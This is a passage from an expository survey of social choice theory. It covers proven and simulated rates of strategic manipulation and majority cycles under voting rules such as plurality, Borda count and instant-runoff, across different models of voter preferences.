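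Mossel and Rácz instead group the profiles by the votes between a and b. In some groups, voter 1 can switch the winner from a to b at almost every profile. Suppose that such groups are common, and that voter 2 can likewise switch the winner from a to c in many of the groups formed by the votes between a and c. Since each kind of group depends only on the votes between one pair, reverse hypercontractivity, the inequality behind Mossel's quantitative Arrow theorem, shows that many profiles belong to groups of both kinds. At these profiles, voters 1 and 2 can make any of a, b and c win by changing their votes, so there is a manipulable profile nearby.

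Otherwise, voter 1's ability to switch the winner between a and b often depends on how voters rank the other alternatives. Many profiles where voter 1 has this ability are then next to profiles with the same votes between a and b where voter 1 lacks it. If another voter's ranking makes the difference, nearby profiles again have three different winners. If voter 1's own ranking makes the difference, then either voter 1 can gain by misreporting or, with the other ballots fixed, voter 1 is a dictator over three or more alternatives. But the whole rule is far from any dictatorship, so changes in the other ballots must often end voter 1's control, and there are manipulable profiles near those where this happens.

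For a rule that is ε-far from every rule that depends on one voter or has at most two possible winners, this gives a minimum share of manipulable profiles of

ε⁵ / (4n⁷ · k¹² · (k!)⁴).

The excluded class is slightly too large. It includes, for example, the rule that always elects voter 1's last choice, which gives voter 1 an obvious reason to lie. The main theorem of Mossel and Rácz excludes only rules that are close to being impossible to manipulate, and it also replaces the factorials with powers of k. Its minimum is

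ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ · n⁶⁷ · k¹⁶⁶).

Most of the size of these exponents comes from narrowing the excluded class. Before that step, the proof gives a lower bound of ε⁵/(10⁹ · n⁷ · k⁴⁶). To narrow the class, Mossel and Rácz had to replace ε with ε³/(10⁶ · n¹² · k²⁴), which the formula raises to the fifth power.

### How large the minimums are

The table gives the minimum share of manipulable profiles for 1,000 voters, four alternatives and ε = 0.1.

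| Theorem | Rules it covers | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | All manipulable rules | 6 × 10⁻¹³⁸¹ |
| Isaksson and colleagues, with factorials | Neutral rules that are not close to depending on one voter | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Isaksson and colleagues, main theorem | The same | 9 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Mossel and Rácz, with factorials | Rules that are not close to depending on one voter or having at most two winners | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
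| Mossel and Rácz, main theorem | Rules that are not close to being impossible to manipulate | 10⁻³⁵⁵ |

None of these figures is large enough to matter in an election. At the rate in either main theorem, a computer that had simulated a billion random elections every second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10²⁶ in total, would probably not have found a single manipulable profile. With four alternatives and fewer than about 225 voters, the general minimum of Mossel and Rácz is lower than the share of profiles made up by the one manipulable profile that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees.

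Papers in this field nevertheless describe these probabilities as "non-negligible". In theoretical computer science, the word means that a probability is at least one divided by a polynomial, here a polynomial in n, k and 1/ε. This limits how quickly the minimum can shrink, but the minimum can still be tiny. Doubling the number of voters from 1,000 to 2,000 divides the main minimum of Isaksson and colleagues by eight and that of Mossel and Rácz by 2⁶⁷, or about 10²⁰. The same change reduces the Gibbard–Satterthwaite minimum from about 10⁻¹³⁸⁰ to 10⁻²⁷⁶⁰. For large enough electorates, any minimum that shrinks polynomially exceeds one that shrinks exponentially, and the ratio between them keeps growing.

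The true rates are probably far higher than these proven minimums. Mossel and Rácz write that their minimums are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them, since they wanted only to show that a polynomial bound is enough. Isaksson and colleagues also suspect that theirs are too low. Their more refined formula gives a lower minimum than their simpler one with up to 19 alternatives, which reflects the method of proof rather than the behaviour of voting rules.

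The minimum share of manipulable profiles must fall as the number of voters n grows. Under plurality, one voter can change the result only when the vote is tied or very nearly tied, so the share shrinks roughly like 1/√n, which is still far slower than 1/n³ or 1/n⁶⁷. Nobody had shown that the minimum must also fall as alternatives are added, and Isaksson and colleagues thought it might even rise for neutral rules.

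### What is left of the computational defence

Isaksson and colleagues concluded that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely", and Mossel and Rácz extended this conclusion to rules that are not neutral. At the profiles counted in their theorems, a voter who knows the other ballots and can calculate the winner can find a successful manipulation by testing a short list of small changes. Under any rule far from the exceptions, the frequency of such opportunities is at least one over a polynomial. These rules therefore cannot meet the usual cryptographic standard, which requires an attacker's chance of success to shrink faster than one over any polynomial.

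The theorem of Isaksson and colleagues does not rule out weaker protection that might be good enough for an election. It allows a rule to be easy to manipulate at one profile in 10³³ and computationally hard at every other manipulable profile. The NP-hardness results also remain true, since they concern the hardest cases and the new theorems concern a possibly tiny share of easy ones.

Mossel writes in the 2020 lecture notes that these theorems show manipulation is "easy on average". This is true only in the sense that someone who can keep drawing new random profiles, voters and lies will find a profitable combination after a polynomial number of attempts on average. A real voter has only one ranking and faces one set of ballots. In a large plurality election with random votes, usually no single voter can gain by lying, so the computational difficulty of finding a profitable lie makes little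 difference.

Friedgut and colleagues gave two further reasons not to abandon the computational approach, and both still hold after the later work. First, real votes are far from uniformly random, and voters might be able to gain by misreporting less often when votes are realistic. Second, the theorems do not show how the opportunities to gain are distributed among voters. A small minority might have nearly all the opportunities that are easy to find, while most voters have none or could not find them efficiently.

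## 2006 to the present: how manipulation depends on the numbers of voters and colluders

The most general lower bound on how often a single voter can gain by misreporting shrinks like 1/n⁶⁷ as the number of voters n grows. Under voting rules used in practice, the true rate shrinks only like 1/√n. Voters who misreport together succeed far more often, and under impartial culture a group of about √n voters is often large enough to succeed.

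### One voter and a near-tie

Plurality voting shows where the square root comes from. Suppose n = 10,000 voters rank three alternatives at random. Each alternative gets about 3,333 first places on average, but the difference between two alternatives' totals has a standard deviation of √(2n/3), or about 82 votes. The winner finishes about 49 votes ahead of the runner-up on average.

A voter can gain only by switching from the third-placed alternative to the runner-up, so the runner-up must be exactly one vote short of winning. For each pair of alternatives, two results meet this condition: an exact tie, and a one-vote lead for whichever of the two would lose a tie. Each result has a probability of about 1/√(4πn/3), or 0.49%, and the third alternative is behind both half the time. With three pairs, the share of manipulable profiles is 3 × 2 × ½ × 0.49%, or about 1.5%. In general, the share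 is roughly 1.47/√n, or 0.15% for a million voters.

At such a profile, about 1,667 of the 10,000 voters rank the third-placed alternative first and the winner last, and any one of them could change the result alone. But a particular voter has this opportunity at only about one profile in 410. Friedgut and colleagues point out that plurality therefore limits how much their theorem can be improved, since a single voter's chance of success has no constant minimum.

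For other rules, such as the Borda count and single transferable vote, the proven lower bound on how often a single voter can manipulate the result long remained well below 1/√n. Xia (2022) proved in *The Impact of a Coalition* that, under impartial culture, this rate is proportional to 1/√n for both rules, for every other scoring rule with whole-number points, and for several methods that always elect a Condorcet winner. The constants may depend exponentially on the number of alternatives, so the theorem is most informative when there are few alternatives.

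### Coalitions of about √n

In the plurality example, each voter who switches from the third-placed alternative to the runner-up brings the runner-up one vote closer to the leader, so B such voters can make the runner-up win if it is no more than about B votes behind. The normal approximation gives the following probabilities for 10,000 voters.

| Colluders (B) | B/√n | Profiles where some group of at most B can gain |
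|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 100 | 1 | 89% |
| 200 | 2 | 99.8% |

The 100 colluders are 1% of this electorate. With a million voters, a group needs 1,000 colluders, or 0.1% of the voters, for the same 89% chance. A larger electorate is therefore harder for a group of fixed size to manipulate, but easier for a group that makes up a fixed share of the voters.

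Xia's theorem also covers groups. For the rules listed above, the probability that some group of at most B voters can gain by misreporting is proportional to B/√n until B reaches about √n, after which it stays above some positive constant. *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (Xia 2021) gives a lower bound for any rule. For B up to √n, the probability that either the rule fails to elect an existing Condorcet winner or some group of at most B voters can gain by misreporting is at least a constant times B/√n. A rule can therefore be much less manipulable than those above only if it sometimes fails to elect a Condorcet winner.

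It is harder for a group to elect the alternative with the lowest score. Under any scoring rule except veto, which elects the alternative with the fewest last places, the probability that B of n voters can profitably elect the lowest-scoring of k alternatives is proportional to (B/√n)^(k−1). With three alternatives, a group a tenth the size of √n has a chance on the order of 1%, because it has to raise the lowest-scoring alternative above two others.

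### How the √n threshold was established

These figures allow the group to form after the votes are known. In many earlier papers, the colluders are a fixed group that wants a particular alternative to win and knows how everyone else votes. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) studied this version for scoring rules, which give points by rank, in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*. They asked whether the number of colluders is usually enough to tell if manipulation is possible.

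If the number of colluders grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, the probability that they can change the result tends to zero. The proof compares how far colluders can shift the score difference between two alternatives with how large that difference typically is. Under the Borda count with three alternatives worth 2, 1 and 0 points, 20 colluders can shift the difference by at most 40 points. Among 10,000 random voters, the difference has a standard deviation of 141 points, so it is usually too large for the colluders to overturn. The theorem assumes a fixed number of alternatives, independent votes that may follow different distributions, and some minimum variation in each voter's score difference between any two alternatives.

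Arkadii Slinko's *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?* bounds the probability of manipulation under impartial culture for rules that give strictly fewer points for each lower place. With n voters, a group of size proportional to n^α, with α below 1/2, succeeds with probability at most a constant times n^(α−1/2). For example, if a group grows like the fourth root of n, from 10 members among 10,000 voters to 100 among 100 million, the bound on its chance of success falls by a factor of ten.

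In *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, Xia and Conitzer (2008) obtained the same bound for almost every common voting rule. Under a generalised scoring rule, each ballot adds a list of numbers to a running total, and the winner depends only on the order of the totals. Single transferable vote qualifies because the list can record which alternative a ballot would support after any combination of eliminations. Xia and Conitzer also showed that groups of manipulators growing faster than √n almost always succeed if votes are independent and identically distributed and some further conditions hold.

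These theorems left open what happens to a group of exactly c√n voters, where c is fixed. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, answered this under four assumptions:

- The number of alternatives is fixed.
- The rule treats all voters alike.
- The votes are independent draws from one distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability.
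- Every alternative keeps at least some fixed chance of winning, however large the electorate.

For generalised scoring rules, the probability that the group can change the winner then tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. This limit changes smoothly with c, approaching 0 as c becomes small and 1 as c becomes large. Mossel and colleagues count any group that can change the result, whether or not its members would prefer the new winner.

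Their result for large c covers every rule that treats voters alike, but its constant is very conservative. For three alternatives under impartial culture, their formula guarantees a given group a 90% chance of being able to elect any alternative only when c is at least about 386. With fewer than about 150,000 voters, a group that size would be larger than the whole electorate.

In simulations, much smaller groups are enough. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) found that a group of about √n could elect a randomly chosen candidate around half the time. For the veto rule with random votes, Walsh (2009) fitted the success probability with 1 − ⅔e^(−B/√n) in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, which gives about 75% at B = √n. Both transitions stayed smooth as the electorate grew.

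The smoothness of the transition bears on whether computational difficulty might protect elections from manipulation. In many other problems, the hardest cases cluster around a sharp threshold. Walsh found no such cluster for coalitions of size near √n, where it was easy to decide whether a group could succeed. Mossel and colleagues read their theorem as a sign that manipulation may be easy to compute in practice. Smooth transitions do accompany easy problems elsewhere, but the theorem does not prove that this holds for voting.

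### When one alternative has a real lead

The √n threshold depends on a near-tie in expected support. Suppose each voter independently puts a first with probability 35%, b with 33% and c with 32%. With 10,000 voters, a's expected lead over b is 200 votes, about 2.4 standard deviations. With a million voters, it is 20,000 votes, about 24 standard deviations. A group of √n = 1,000 voters then has almost no chance of closing that gap, and the probability that a single voter can gain is below 10⁻¹³⁰.

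Procaccia and Rosenschein proved a general version for scoring rules when votes are independent and identically distributed and the number of colluders grows faster than √n but remains a vanishing share of the electorate. The colluders can almost always decide which alternative wins among those tied for the highest expected score, but if only one alternative has that score, it almost always wins whatever they do.

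With a real lead, the threshold therefore moves from √n to a fixed share of the electorate, about 2% in the example. Xia proved that below this share the probability of success shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. But a national party's supporters can make up more than 2% of voters, so they may still be able to manipulate a rule that is safe from small groups.

### Which rules resist large coalitions

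Comparisons between rules depend on the measure used. Pritchard and Slinko, in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, compared scoring rules by the average number of voters needed to change the result, whether or not those voters gain from the change. With three or four alternatives, this average is largest under the Borda count. With five or more, it is largest under a rule that gives one point to each alternative in the top half of the ballot.

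The Borda count does much worse if everyone who prefers some challenger to the winner can collude. Impartial culture doesn't help much in comparing rules on this measure, because under it nearly every profile in a large electorate is manipulable for many rules. If all tallies of three alternatives are equally likely instead, the manipulable share approaches 7/24 (29%) for plurality, 3/16 (19%) for Copeland's method, which counts pairwise wins, and about one half for Borda as the electorate grows, according to Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances to Influence an Election*.

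Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, used a model in which each voter holds the same fixed ranking with probability θ and a uniformly random ranking otherwise. Each voting rule has a critical value of θ. As the electorate grows, the probability that some group can gain by voting insincerely tends to 1 below this value and to 0 above it.

Plurality with three alternatives illustrates the calculation. Let the favoured ranking be a, b, c. The voters who prefer b to a, a share of (1 − θ)/2, can all vote for b. Alternative a still gets the votes of everyone who ranks it first, a share of θ + (1 − θ)/3. The group can make b win if its share is larger, which happens when θ is below 1/7. At θ = 1/7, 43% of voters rank a first, and 29% rank each rival first.

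| Rule | 3 alternatives | 5 alternatives | 11 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Plurality with a runoff | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Black | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Borda | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Instant-runoff is single transferable vote with one winner. The second, fourth and fifth rows contain Condorcet methods, which all elect the Condorcet winner when there is one but differ in how they choose a winner when there isn't. Maximin elects the alternative whose worst pairwise result is best. To beat a Condorcet winner under maximin, colluders rank it below some third alternative so that it appears to lose to that alternative. Only three alternatives matter in this attack, so a longer ballot does not make it easier.

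The zero for instant-runoff comes from what Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, calls a Super Condorcet Winner. This is an alternative that has more than an equal share of first places in every set that contains it. It has more than half against any one rival, more than a third in any set of three, and so on. Suppose colluders want d to replace a Super Condorcet Winner a. They need a to be eliminated in some round while d remains. But voters who rank a first among the remaining alternatives prefer a to d, so they have no reason to join the colluders. Their honest votes keep a above the average, so instant-runoff, which eliminates only the lowest alternative, cannot eliminate a.

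One of Durand's examples has 11 voters: five rank b, a, c; four rank a, c, b; and two rank c, a, b. Under plurality, b wins with five votes, but the last two voters can elect a by ranking it first. Under instant-runoff, a wins when everyone votes honestly. Candidate a has four of the 11 first places and beats b by 6 to 5 and c by 9 to 2, so it is a Super Condorcet Winner and no group can gain by voting dishonestly.

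### Real ballots and film ratings

Durand tested the predictions on 162 American political elections, with between 1,560 and 299,107 voters, and on 2,243 sets of films, each rated in full by at least 1,000 Netflix users. Both collections range from three to eleven candidates. In almost every case, a computer search determined whether a group of any size could benefit by misreporting its preferences.

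Instant-runoff was manipulable in fewer than 12% of the Netflix profiles at every number of candidates. With five candidates, the ranking of the rules by manipulability closely matched the model's in both collections, except for two less common rules, Bucklin and Coombs. Plurality with a runoff became more manipulable than maximin at seven or eight candidates, close to the nine that the model predicts. This agreement is impressive for a model with no fitted parameters, although the model predicts only the order of the rules, not how often each is manipulable.

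The political elections were much less manipulable than the film profiles. In 41% of them, some candidate was so strong that no group of voters could gain by manipulating any Condorcet method, compared with 7% of the film profiles. Both rates depend on the assumption that the recorded preferences are honest. Many of the political ballots listed only a few candidates, and Durand completed them at random.

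The Bell Labs abstract *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) covers 22 voting systems and finds instant-runoff and its variants generally the most resistant to coalitional manipulation, but this advantage seems to disappear when voters and candidates lie along a single left–right line. For example, suppose 40 voters rank left, centre, right; 35 rank right, centre, left; 13 rank centre, left, right; and 12 rank centre, right, left. The centre candidate would beat either rival head to head, but has only 25 first places and is eliminated first. The left candidate then beats the right by 53 to 47. If six of the right candidate's supporters rank the centre candidate first instead, the right candidate is eliminated and the centre candidate beats the left by 60 to 40, a result those six voters prefer to a win for the left.

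### What a manipulator has to know

These counts include profitable misreports that nobody could have found before the election. Under plurality, a voter with no information does worse on average by misreporting. Suppose a voter in a large random electorate ranks the candidates c, b, a and votes for b instead of c. The switch is equally likely to elect b instead of a or a instead of c. It is twice as likely to elect b instead of c, because it changes the margin between those two by two votes. The value of a cancels out when these gains and losses are added, so however much the voter dislikes a, the switch brings an average loss proportional to how much they prefer c to b.

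If a reliable poll shows that only a and b can win, voting for b can no longer hurt. But with 10,000 random voters, switching from c to b elects b in only about 0.7% of the cases in which a and b finish in the top two. A voter who dislikes deserting c could reasonably ignore so small a chance.

Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki compared plurality and instant-runoff voting, using preferences from election surveys. They found that voters who are unsure how others will vote gain less on average from strategic voting under instant-runoff than under plurality.

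Rules also differ in how much coordination a group needs. A simple plan is for every colluder to rank the challenger first and the current winner last, leaving the other candidates in their honest order. Under the Borda count, this plan worked at every manipulable profile in Durand's two collections. Under instant-runoff, in more than three quarters of the manipulable political elections, both this plan and every plan in which all colluders cast the same ballot failed. The group had to assign different ballots to different members, which requires fairly exact knowledge of the other votes and members who follow instructions.

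Wesley Holliday, Alexander Kristoffersen and Eric Pacuit trained neural networks to misreport one voter's preferences in simulated committees of 5 to 21 voters with three to six candidates. The networks received different kinds of partial information about the other votes, such as who was leading. They learned to gain by manipulating the Borda count even with limited information. Under instant-runoff they mostly failed, although an ideal manipulator who knew every vote could gain a good deal.

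## 2003 to 2022: what happens when rankings are not uniformly random

Almost every rate calculated so far assumes impartial culture, in which no alternative has more support than another. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, remark that scholars widely consider this assumption unrealistic, yet textbooks keep repeating the results based on it. The assumption is difficult to replace because no other probability model is generally accepted.

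No theorem can cover every distribution of votes, as Friedgut and colleagues pointed out. For example, majority rule never cycles if all voters always submit the same ranking. Any general result therefore has to exclude some distributions, and the choice of which to exclude matters a lot.

### Three populations

Suppose the voters are a random sample from a large population, so that each independently draws a ranking from the same distribution. Whether majority rule cycles in a large sample then depends mainly on the majorities in the population. Here are three populations with three alternatives:

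- **Leaning.** Each voter holds the ranking a > b > c with probability 10%, and a uniformly random ranking otherwise. In the population, 55% prefer a to b, 55% prefer b to c and 55% prefer a to c.
- **Tied.** All rankings are equally likely, as under impartial culture.
- **Cyclic.** With probability 30%, a voter holds one of the three rankings from Condorcet's example (a > b > c, b > c > a or c > a > b, with equal chances), and a uniformly random ranking otherwise. In the population, 55% prefer a to b, 55% prefer b to c and 55% prefer c to a.

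The normal approximation gives these probabilities of a majority cycle:

| Population | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning | 7% | 0.07% | Less than 1 in 10²² |
| Tied | 8.7% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Cyclic | 56% | 99.8% | All but 1 in 10²² |

In the leaning population, a cycle in which a beats b and b beats c also requires an upset, with c beating a against the population's preference. The opposite cycle requires two upsets. The chance of an upset falls exponentially with the number of voters, by at least a factor of ten for roughly every 460 added. In the cyclic population, only an upset can prevent a cycle. The tied population has no preference for a larger sample to reveal, so the probability of a cycle tends to a constant.

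The number of voters needed depends on the margins. According to Tsetlin and colleagues, if every pairwise margin in the population is at least 10 percentage points, 951 voters are enough to reduce the chance of an upset on any one pair to 0.1%. The number grows with the inverse square of the margin, so margins of one point require about 95,000. A town and a country with the same distribution of opinion can therefore have very different cycle rates.

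In *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, List (2001) calls impartial culture a "rather unstable limiting case". In List's example, one ranking is slightly more likely than 1/6, another is less likely by the same amount, and the other four stay at 1/6. The probability of a cycle then tends to zero as the number of voters grows. Equally small changes that follow Condorcet's pattern make it tend to one. List considered the first kind of change more plausible because cycles seem to be rare in practice.

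The Mallows model, a standard way of describing voters who roughly agree, belongs to the leaning case. It starts from a central ranking, and the probability of any other ranking is proportional to φᵈ, where φ is a number between 0 and 1 and d is the number of pairs on which the two rankings differ. Caizergues and colleagues suggest that few people have studied Condorcet winners in this model because the answer is trivial for large electorates, where the alternative at the top of the central ranking almost certainly wins.

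The three cases also explain why about one in sixteen large electorates cycles when all tallies are equally likely. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, one can generate such an electorate by drawing a population at random and then sampling voters independently from it. Exact ties in the population have probability zero, so 1/16 is the share of populations that are cyclic.

### A worst case, with conditions

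Tsetlin and colleagues proved that, for three alternatives, impartial culture gives the highest limiting cycle probability of any population whose majorities are transitive. A population weakly prefers x to y if at least as many people prefer x to y as prefer y to x. Its majorities are transitive if, whenever it weakly prefers x to y and y to z, it also weakly prefers x to z. Voters draw their rankings independently and may be indifferent between alternatives.

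The proof first excludes every population in which some pair has a clear majority. In such a population, under the transitivity condition, a cycle in either direction requires at least one upset, so the probability of a cycle tends to zero. Only populations that tie on all three pairs remain.

For voters without ties, the second step follows from the sign notation. Every ranking has two equal signs and one opposite sign, so one pair of columns agrees and two disagree. The products of the three pairs of columns therefore add up to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In a tied population, the three correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ also add up to −1, and the limiting cycle probability is

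p = 1/4 + (arcsin ρ₁ + arcsin ρ₂ + arcsin ρ₃)/(2π).

Given that the three correlations have a fixed sum, the probability of a cycle is largest when each is −1/3, as under impartial culture. Suppose instead that a quarter of voters hold a > b > c, a quarter hold its reverse, and the other four rankings split the remaining half equally. The correlations are then 0, −1/2 and −1/2, and the probability of a cycle is exactly 1/12, or about 8.3%. If voters hold only a > b > c and its reverse, the probability is zero.

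Bradford Jones and colleagues ran a simulation that let voters be indifferent, to make the model more realistic. With three alternatives and 1,000,001 voters, the cycle probability fell from 8.8% to 5.6%. Tsetlin and colleagues reply that any departure from impartial culture, realistic or not, reduces the probability unless the population has a cycle built in. Allowing indifference gives 13 possible rankings instead of six, but the maximum cycle probability without a built-in cycle is still 8.8%. A lower cycle probability therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model better describes how groups decide.

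The theorem covers only the limit of large electorates. Suppose 50.2% of a population hold a > b > c, 24.9% hold c > a > b and 24.9% hold b > c > a. About three quarters prefer a to b, and about the same share prefer b to c, but only 50.2% prefer a to c. These majorities are transitive, so the probability of a cycle tends to zero as the number of voters grows. With 1,001 voters, however, c beats a in about 45% of samples, and nearly all of these are cycles. With a million voters, the rate is about 0.003%. For any fixed number of voters that is not too small, a population of this kind can bring the rate close to one half.

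Tsetlin and colleagues conjectured that impartial culture is also the worst case for more than three alternatives, but considered a rigorous proof intractable. They argued mainly that maximizing the overall probability of a cycle should require maximizing it in every set of three alternatives.

Without the transitivity condition, impartial culture is far from the worst case. Sauermann proved that, for any number of alternatives k and any odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner is least likely when each voter picks at random from k rankings that follow the same circular order but start at different alternatives. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari had argued the same in 2005. With three alternatives, these are Condorcet's three rankings, and a Condorcet winner exists only if more than half the voters rank the same alternative first. The probability of no Condorcet winner is then 22% with three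 voters, 63% with 11 and more than 99.9% with 101.

This disproved William Gehrlein's claim that the paradox is most likely when the population is close to evenly divided on every pair. In Sauermann's worst case with ten alternatives, 90% of the population prefers each alternative to the next one in the cycle. Cycles can therefore persist despite very large majorities, but only under a very particular pattern of opinion.

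### An adversary and some noise

In all these populations, every voter draws from the same distribution. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, allowed the distributions to differ by adapting smoothed analysis. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed this method to explain why the simplex algorithm, which solves optimisation problems, is fast in practice although contrived inputs can make it very slow. Smoothed analysis measures an algorithm's average performance when an adversary chooses the worst input and random noise then disturbs it slightly.

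In Xia's version, an adversary chooses each voter's distribution over rankings from a set Π of allowed distributions, and each voter then draws a ranking independently. The adversary can coordinate these choices in any way, so voters' underlying opinions can be closely related even though the noise is independent. Xia assumes that the number of alternatives is fixed, that Π is closed, and that every distribution in Π gives every ranking at least some fixed positive probability.

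Under these assumptions, the highest cycle probability that the adversary can achieve falls exponentially with the number of voters if no average of distributions in Π has a majority cycle, even when ties count as links. Otherwise, the probability stays above a positive constant for infinitely many electorate sizes. It cannot decline slowly, for example like 1/√n, as a single voter's chance of a profitable misreport does under many rules.

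The test uses averages because the adversary can assign different distributions to different voters. Suppose Π contains three distributions, each leaning towards a different one of Condorcet's three rankings. Each has transitive majorities, but if the adversary assigns each to a third of the voters, the average has cyclic majorities. Even a lot of noise may not prevent this. If each ballot has a 70% chance of being a uniformly random ranking instead of the assigned one, the average still has a cycle of 55% majorities. With about 1,000 voters, the probability of a cycle is then over 99.7%.

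The good case is quite demanding because ties count as links. If Π treats all alternatives alike, averaging any distribution in it over all relabellings of the alternatives gives the uniform distribution, under which every pair ties. Xia later noted that common sets of Mallows distributions also average to the uniform distribution, since they allow any central ranking. Cycles therefore disappear only if the possible opinions share a bias that the adversary cannot cancel out. Xia concludes that the paradox "may not be a big concern in practice" in some natural settings, but whether a given setting qualifies is an empirical question.

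Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) used a slightly narrower model in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* to find out which failures noise can remove. Their adversary chooses a complete starting profile, and the same kind of noise then disturbs each ranking independently. A parameter φ sets the amount of noise, from none at 0 to impartial culture at 1.

They found that the answer depends on the shape of the set of bad profiles. Suppose 60% of voters rank a, b, c and 40% rank b, c, a. Alternative a beats both rivals by 60 to 40, but under a Borda count with 2, 1 and 0 points, b wins with 140 points per 100 voters to 120 for a. The Borda count also rejects the majority's choice in all profiles with similar proportions, so a little noise doesn't correct the result. Violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives also survived a little noise under every rule they studied.

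Noise protects against small groups of misreporters, because they can succeed only when the votes are near a boundary between one winner and another. Whatever starting point the adversary chooses, the chance that a group whose size grows more slowly than √n can succeed tends to zero under nearly all standard rules, as it does under impartial culture.

Such guarantees may require very large electorates. In the general bounds, the number of voters required depends on the probability of the least likely ranking after noise, and dividing that probability by ten multiplies the number by 1,000. With five alternatives and φ = 1/2, Mallows noise reverses a ranking about once in 10,000 draws, 81 times less often than uniform noise does, so the bound requires over half a million times as many voters. Flanigan and colleagues therefore analysed Mallows noise separately. They found that plurality and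 the Borda count need far fewer voters than the general bound suggests, but that the number needed for maximin and veto grows exponentially with the number of alternatives.

Flanigan and colleagues also found that noise resolves Arrow's theorem with high probability, though for a trivial reason. A rule that copies voter 1's ranking at all but a few profiles has no dictator by Arrow's definition, and noise almost never produces one of the exceptions. They proposed a slightly stronger version of the theorem that closes this loophole, and left open whether noise resolves that version too.

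### Arrow's theorem for other distributions

For pairwise rules in general, the quantitative Arrow theorem already excludes near-dictatorships, and Mossel extended it beyond impartial culture in the original paper. The extension covers independent voters who share any distribution in which each ranking is as likely as its reverse and every ranking is possible. If α is the probability of the least likely ranking, a rule that is ε-far from every rule that never cycles has a paradox probability of at least

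exp(−C₁/(α · ε^C₂)), where C₂ = 3 + 1/(2α²)

and C₁ is a positive number that depends only on α. Under impartial culture with three alternatives, α is 1/6 and C₂ is 21, the exponent in Mossel's main theorem. If the least likely ranking has a probability of 1%, C₂ is 5,003, so a minimum that was already negligible becomes far smaller.

In these symmetric distributions, for every pair of alternatives a and b, exactly half the population prefers a to b. The extension therefore covers only tied populations, where a positive limit is least surprising. The later version in *On reverse hypercontractivity* does not need symmetry, so it also covers populations with clear majorities.

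The theorem is consistent with the leaning population, where majority rule almost never cycles in a large electorate. It measures the distance between two rules by how often they differ on profiles from the same distribution. With 1,001 voters from the leaning population, majority rule returns a > b > c at least 99.7% of the time. By this measure it is almost identical to a rule that ignores the votes and always returns a > b > c, which never cycles.

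A pairwise rule can still cycle often in such a population if its results are uncertain. Suppose a needs more than 55% of the votes to beat b or c, and b needs more than 55% to beat c. All three contests are then close, and the rule cycles in about 8.7% of large electorates. By the general theorem, cycles are rare with independent voters only if the rule is close to one that never cycles under any distribution, or if the electorate's opinions make the results nearly certain.

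### Voters who influence one another

Real voters also talk to each other and follow the same news, so their rankings are not independent. Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, studied a model from statistical physics that Giacomo Raffaelli and Matteo Marsili had already applied to majority voting. The probability of a profile is proportional to

exp(−(β/n) · Σ d(i, j)),

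where d(i, j) is the number of pairs of alternatives that voters i and j rank differently, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of voters. The parameter β sets how strongly voters tend to agree. At β = 0 the model is impartial culture. At any β, each voter considered alone is still equally likely to hold any ranking, so the model gives no alternative an advantage in advance.

With three alternatives, the behaviour changes at β = 3/4. Below this value, the quantitative Arrow theorem holds, again with a minimum that does not depend on the number of voters. For majority rule, Koehler and Mossel found the exact limit:

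p = 1 − 3·arccos(3/(4β − 9))/(2π).

| Strength of agreement (β) | Limiting cycle probability under majority rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% |
| 0.25 | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.9% |
| Above 0.75 | 0%, at an exponential rate |

Even very slight agreement between voters can make cycles much less likely. At β = 0.5 with 1,000 voters, any two voters' choices between a and b have a correlation of only about 0.002, yet the cycle probability is less than half its value under impartial culture. Such small correlations matter because their effects add up across about half a million pairs of voters.

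Agreement between voters works against cycles because of how it affects the group's three margins (a over b, b over c and c over a). The sum of the margins measures how strongly the group tends towards a cycle, and the differences between them measure how strongly it tends towards a ranking. No single voter's preferences can form a cycle, so voters who copy each other mostly reinforce the differences. At β = 0.7, the variance of the differences is 15 times what it is under impartial culture, while the variance of the sum is only 1.3 times as large.

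As β approaches 3/4, the variance of the differences grows without limit. Beyond that point, the electorate settles on a common lean that is not determined in advance. It then behaves like the leaning population, and the probability of a majority cycle falls exponentially with the number of voters. Majority rule is as good as possible in the sense that, whenever its own cycle probability does not vanish, the cycle probability of another pairwise rule can vanish only if that rule approaches one that never cycles.

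Koehler and Mossel proved the quantitative Arrow theorem for k alternatives when β is below 1/(k − 1), and showed that the electorate develops a common lean when β is above 3/(k + 1). They conjecture that 3/(k + 1) is the true threshold, as it is for three alternatives.

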